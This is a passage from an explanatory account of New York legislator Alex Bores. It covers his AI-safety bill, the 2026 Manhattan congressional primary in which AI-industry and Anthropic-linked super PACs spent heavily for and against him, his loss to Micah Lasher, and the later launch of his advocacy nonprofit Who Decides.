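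Bores had, however, joined Gounardes, Scott Wiener and the two sponsors of the Illinois law on September 3 in calling on the leading AI companies to agree on a slower pace of development, with third parties checking that they kept to it. *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026) described such coordination as "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe, but said it should not replace legislation. The proposed agreement was still voluntary, and Bores had argued for the RAISE Act on the grounds that competition weakens such promises. S10731 would give the state some power to slow companies that did not agree.

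Hochul has not committed to the bill, though in September she said the state might require safeguards such as a kill switch, which Bores had left out of his first bill. As of November 2, S10731 was in the Senate Rules Committee. The two-year legislative term ends with 2026, so unless both houses pass the bill before then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January under a new number.

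## October 2025 to December 2026: the congressional race and its aftermath

In September 2025 Jerry Nadler, who had represented Manhattan in Congress since the 1990s, announced that he would retire. Bores entered the race to succeed him in October, when the RAISE Act had not yet been sent to Governor Hochul. New York's 12th Congressional District runs from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and has the highest income per person of any district in the country, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). The district is so heavily Democratic that the winner of the party's primary on June 23, 2026 would almost certainly become its next member of Congress.

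Bores said he was running because of the effect of fast-moving technology on American democracy, and he cited Donald Trump's close ties to technology executives. His background suited that argument, since he had worked in the industry and then written a law to regulate it. But he had also spent more than four years at Palantir, which many Manhattan Democrats associated with deportations.

### The first target

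Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. The group says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress, not the states, to write it. TechCrunch described its preferred approach as light-touch or no-touch.

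On November 17 the group named Bores as its first target. Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025) reported that the group's leaders said he had pushed "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's edge in AI. In these remarks they questioned his motives and the bill's effects, not his grasp of the technology.

Bores treated his knowledge as the real issue in his reply, the post on X that cited his degree and patents. He wrote that if the group's backers were "scared of people who understand their business regulating their business", they were "telling on themselves". Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that he then linked to his fundraising page and appealed for help against "Trump megadonors".

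The line was effective, but the investors had a simpler reason to oppose Bores: they disliked his bill. Silicon Valley had fought California's SB 1047 just as hard, even though its author, Scott Wiener, is a lawyer. At most, Bores's technical background made him a more persuasive advocate for regulation and therefore more useful to defeat.

Alyssa Cass, the Bores campaign's communications strategist, had another explanation. She said the group wanted politicians in Washington to believe that anyone who tried to regulate "the AI oligarchs" would face "complete political destruction", according to Janssen (2026), in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, made the same argument, comparing the group to a great power that attacks a small country to prove it is serious.

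People outside the campaign also thought deterrence was part of the plan. Adam Kovacevich, whose trade group, the Chamber of Progress, had called for a veto of the RAISE Act, said both sides were spending partly to send a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future also kept attacking Bores after it had accepted the amended law, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Beating him could no longer change that law, but it could keep him from writing a federal one and might deter other legislators.

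### The advertisements

The first ad against him ran in December 2025 and was about AI. It argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to WYSU. That objection became much weaker the same month, when Hochul and the sponsors agreed to base New York's law on California's.

The second ad, in January, said Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars from "building and selling the tech for ICE", the immigration agency. The narrator said Bores was "running from his past" while an image of his LinkedIn page appeared, according to CNN's Wright in *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*, and added, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech. Manhattan is smarter than that." City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) reports that Think Big PAC, an affiliate of Leading the Future, had spent nearly $120,000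 on the first ad and reported spending $326,000 on the second.

A LinkedIn page shows where someone worked, but not what he built or which customers used it. Bores has always said he never worked on the ICE contract, and no public evidence contradicts him. Common Dreams reported that current and former Palantir employees told Fast Company they considered the ad highly deceptive.

The narrower claim about "Bores' tech" is harder to settle. Software companies commonly reuse code, so an engineer who never worked on a contract can still have written code that the customer runs. Bores's campaign said that Palantir had used the patented database system to read big banks' loan tapes (data files listing individual loans) for the Justice Department, and not for ICE. That fits the patent's description of the system, but only Palantir could confirm it.

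The group was funded by the technology industry, but it attacked Bores for having worked in that industry because this let it tie him to ICE. The RAISE Act was popular with New Yorkers, so an ad attacking it risked advertising his best issue. ICE was a much more damaging subject in a district this liberal. Federal agents had killed two people in Minneapolis that January, and most of the Democratic candidates, including Bores, wanted to abolish the agency. Micah Lasher, the Upper West Side assemblymember who became Bores's main rival, traveled to Minneapolis to join the protests.

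The ad also used his credentials against him without disputing them. Bores needed voters to value his years in the industry, and he had spent more of them at Palantir than at any other employer. Talking about his experience therefore gave voters more reason to ask where he had got it. He could answer that he had quit over ICE, but that took longer to say than the accusation, and reporters were already questioning that account of his departure.

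Bores's campaign sent cease-and-desist letters to Think Big and to television stations running the ad. The campaign called the ad's claims "false and defamatory" and complained that the group had bought the airtime too late on a Friday for stations to pull the ad over the weekend. Josh Vlasto, who works for both Leading the Future and Think Big, responded by accusing Bores of hypocrisy and demanding that he disclose everything he had done at Palantir and everything he had been paid.

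Bores could make the same accusation, since Lonsdale had helped found the company the ad condemned. Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the network's Republican PAC, not to Think Big, its Democratic one. That may be accurate, but both PACs belong to the same network and serve the same purpose.

Bores publicly claimed to welcome the attention, telling WIRED in November that he wanted to thank the group for "their partnership" in raising the issue of AI regulation. By June he was more somber. *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (Bores, 2026) predicted in its subheading that the race would show other politicians "whether AI can be checked at all".

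### Money on his side

For the first few months, Bores could fairly describe the race as one legislator against a very rich industry. He bought no advertising of his own until May 11, by which time he was a front-runner, according to The Verge (2026). But other groups had begun spending on his behalf, and they eventually spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future.

The largest was a network set up to oppose Leading the Future. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, runs it. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, supports federal AI rules but opposes overriding state laws until the federal rules are strong enough to replace them. An allied super PAC, Jobs and Democracy, bought the ads for Bores. In February 2026 Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million.

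News reports often shortened this to Anthropic paying for Bores's campaign. The headline on Brown and colleagues' article describes Anthropic itself as spending $10 million to rescue him. Anthropic says its donation could not be used for federal election activity. A spokesman for the group said the money was restricted to educating the public about AI policy, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. If the group kept to that restriction, none of the $20 million bought ads for Bores.

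The restriction limits election spending less than it appears to, because a group that no longer has to pay for public education from its general funds can spend more of those funds on elections. Outsiders cannot tell how much this helped Bores, because Public First Action does not have to name its donors. Carson told the Associated Press that the group had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything, and he has said that employees of OpenAI and Google also contributed.

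Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million. He said he got involved because of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates". A smaller super PAC, Dream NYC, disclosed only one donor, an Anthropic employee who gave $50,000.

Guardrails Alliance, which registered in May, had different backers, including the American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of University Professors, the Working Families Party, and current and former tech workers. *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC* (Wimbish, 2026) reports that the group had raised $5 million but spent only $250,000 on its first two ads for Bores, five days before the vote. The group knew it could not match the industry's spending, so it used its ads to tell voters who was paying for the others. Its backers are the best evidence that support for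 Bores went beyond AI companies and their investors, although their help came too late to do much.

Employees of AI companies also gave directly to Bores's campaign. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists $186,000 from employees at Anthropic, $73,800 from those at Google and $57,500 from those at OpenAI. The OpenAI employees were donating while their company's president was helping to fund the attacks on Bores.

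### A second attack on his independence

His opponents also used this support against him. Vlasto said it proved that Anthropic had always planned to spend millions to send Bores to Congress, and Leading the Future called him the only candidate who was bought and paid for. His rivals raised the issue in debates. Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family with a large social media following, told him he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

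Bores answered that the fight was over whether to regulate powerful companies, and that teachers, tech workers and progressive activists had joined his side. The bill's history is evidence against the charge that he was Anthropic's tool, because he had written it before any of this money arrived and had argued publicly with Anthropic's Jack Clark over its terms.

Leading the Future named Bores in November 2025 and began running ads in December, two months before Anthropic announced its donation. It also told Janssen that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war, which is wrong in this race. Kovacevich makes a more defensible claim, that the industry created Leading the Future because Anthropic had been backing state AI laws, but that is about support for legislation, not election spending.

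The charge still somewhat weakened Bores's main argument, that he understood the AI companies and was independent of them. Once groups linked to one of those companies were spending millions to elect him, a voter with little time for the details could reasonably question his independence.

### What the totals measure

Published figures for the spending range from under $10 million to more than $40 million. Most of the differences come from when each count was made and what it includes.

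Transformer's breakdown, from around the start of June, shows that Think Big spent $4.17 million against Bores and three other groups spent $5.5 million for him: $3.01 million from Jobs and Democracy, $1.9 million from a super PAC called You Can Push Back and about $580,000 from Dream NYC. In the same period The New York Times counted $6.5 million from four super PACs, but this included spending against his opponents as well as for him.

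Later spending totals are much higher because both sides spent heavily at the end of the race. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) used Politico's tally on election night. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026), a summary of The Verge's reporting, gives the most precise figures, which come from Federal Election Commission data.

| Date (2026) | Source | Against Bores | For Bores | What the figures cover |
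| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May | The Verge | $2.4 million | Not given | Estimate for Leading the Future |
| Around June 1 | Transformer | $4.17 million | $5.5 million | AI-focused super PACs |
| June 17 | Brown and colleagues | $7.6 million | Over $10 million | Leading the Future; groups partly funded by Anthropic. Larsen's $3.5 million pledge is extra |
| June 23 | Janssen | Over $7 million | $21 million | The second figure is Leading the Future's count of its opponents' spending |
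| June 23 | City & State | About $8 million | About $18 million | Anthropic-linked super PACs and Larsen's |
| June 24 | AInauten | $8.15 million | $19.26 million | Federal election data |

The June 24 figures are the best for the AI fight, and they total $27.41 million. By that count, Leading the Future fell short of the $10 million that Bores said its donors had pledged, a sum that appeared in the headline of his article.

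In a September report on Bores, Gioino put total outside spending in the race at more than $40 million. This could include spending unrelated to AI, such as that of former mayor Michael Bloomberg's super PAC, which backed Lasher. Groups outside the AI fight would have to have spent about $13 million for the total to be right. That is possible, but the Associated Press article Gioino links to for the total does not contain that figure, so the total is best treated as unconfirmed.

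Even the lower figure was unusually large. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that AI-related super PACs had spent a little over $50 million on 35 elections in 2026 by late June. More than half of that money went into this primary.

### The result

Lasher won with 39.1% of the vote to Bores's 35%, in the count reported the day after the primary. Schlossberg got about 11%, Nina Schwalbe 7% and George Conway, a lawyer known for attacking Trump, 6%. Bores lost by about 5,000 votes, according to The Information. He told supporters that "we made a mark that won't soon be forgotten."

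Reporters disagreed about which side of the AI fight had won. City & State listed OpenAI among the night's winners. AInauten called it a draw, and Rogelberg thought neither company had got what it paid for.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the attack ads, one obvious explanation for Bores's loss, had largely backfired. He said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash lifted him to within a few thousand votes of a seat. Calvin also took the group's failure to celebrate the defeat as a sign that it knew it wasn't responsible. Asked about the loss, Vlasto said only that Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework.

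Calvin is probably right about the early months. Bores was one of many little-known candidates in November, when Leading the Future, a $100 million super PAC, singled him out and brought him national coverage that he could not have bought. But the group had spent only about $2.4 million by mid-May, when he was already a front-runner. An Emerson College poll on May 21 had Bores and Lasher about level. Leading the Future spent more than two-thirds of its total in the last six weeks, and its ads could have hurt him in June even if they helped him in the winter.

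Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by $11 million, so he should have won if the volume of advertising alone had decided the race. Voters may have tired of both campaigns, or the pro-Bores money may have made the claim that he belonged to Anthropic more believable. Nobody can separate these effects without a good survey of why people voted as they did.

Lasher also had strong advantages unrelated to AI. Nadler endorsed him on February 9, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026). Hochul, whose policy director he had been, also endorsed him. The Verge (2026) listed his ties to the city's political establishment and Bloomberg's support among the factors that could decide the race. It also noted that Mayor Zohran Mamdani had endorsed nobody, so the race was more about the candidates themselves than other New York primaries were that year.

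Geography helped Lasher too. He came from the West Side, which had been Nadler's base, and had won his 2024 Assembly primary there with 53% of 13,210 votes, or about 7,000, according to West Side Rag's *Micah Lasher Wins UWS/Morningside Heights State Assembly Democratic Primary*. Bores had won his on the East Side in 2022 with 3,207. The comparison is rough, because the two primaries had different fields and some of Lasher's voters live north of the congressional district. But Lasher probably started the congressional race, which he won by 5,000 votes, with more people who had already voted for him. Bores's support was less local, with only 12% of his campaign contributions as of February coming from inside the district.

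The other candidates together won about a quarter of the vote, several times the margin between the top two. If Schlossberg had dropped out, his voters could have widened that margin or reversed the result.

These local explanations seem strong enough to account for a four-point loss without the ads. The Palantir attack may still have hurt Bores, and moving about one voter in fifty from him to Lasher would have been enough to decide the race.

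### What the race says about AI regulation

Lasher, the winner, also supported AI regulation, so the result does not show that voters rejected it. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and backed a moratorium on building data centers. Before the vote, Carson had said that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "we win either way". In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them.

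The result doesn't show much about the value of technical expertise either. Bores had said Congress needed someone who understood the technology, but City & State had expected the race to depend largely on how the candidates would fight Trump. A year earlier, Bores had doubted that AI would rank near the top of a poll in his district. Some voters may have accepted that he knew more about AI than Lasher did and still preferred Lasher for other reasons.

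The $8 million in attack ads might deter other legislators from sponsoring a bill even if they thought the ads had failed, since few people want to go through that. But they would also have seen $19 million come in to defend Bores. Axios found little sign of fear that week. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won his state Senate race on the same day, after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill and he had made super PAC money a campaign issue. Any deterrent effect would be hard to measure, though, because it would mostly consist of bills that nobody introduced.

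Kovacevich thought both sides had fallen short. Leading the Future had not kept a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat, and Carson's network had missed its chance to say it had "elected a vocal AI regulation champion".

### Who Decides

On September 15, 2026, Bores and Anna Myers, his former chief of staff, launched a nonprofit called Who Decides. It had raised $10 million and hoped to raise another $20 million in 2027, ahead of the 2028 elections, Gioino reported for Fortune.

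Bores does not expect to outspend Leading the Future, although he said he wished he could. He plans to work in 11 battleground states through organizations that are already active there and that Democrats trust. Who Decides would help each organization develop its own position on AI and look for what he called "a shared floor of an agenda".

This resembles the broad coalition he built for the RAISE Act. It is a sensible use of a limited budget, because a union or a parents' group has more credibility with its members on AI than a new nonprofit run by a defeated candidate. But groups with such different concerns may agree on very little, and minimum standards that all of them accept might leave out the frontier-model rules Bores cares about most. Who Decides also lacks a finished bill to rally supporters around, which the RAISE Act coalition had.

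Bores argues that the time to do this is limited, because persuading people will be harder once the parties settle into fixed positions. On Medicare, he said, most voters have "an answer key in their head", but on AI "even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs".

He told Gioino that 80% of Americans, across both parties, want more regulation of AI. Independent polling leans the same way, but less strongly. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. The day after the launch, Gold (2026) reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* that half of voters in another poll said AI was moving too fast.

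Gioino compares this to gun control, where majorities have wanted stricter laws for decades and Congress has rarely acted. Broad agreement has little effect if most people vote on other issues, as they may well have in Manhattan. Organizing through existing groups is meant to fix that by giving politicians a constituency that will notice what they do.

Bores said he had heard from seven major presidential candidates since his defeat, and from 16 members of Congress in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September. All of them were Democrats, though he said he was open to talking with anyone. The RAISE Act had passed both houses of the New York legislature with Republican votes. A federal version would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress, so Bores would need some Republican support either way.
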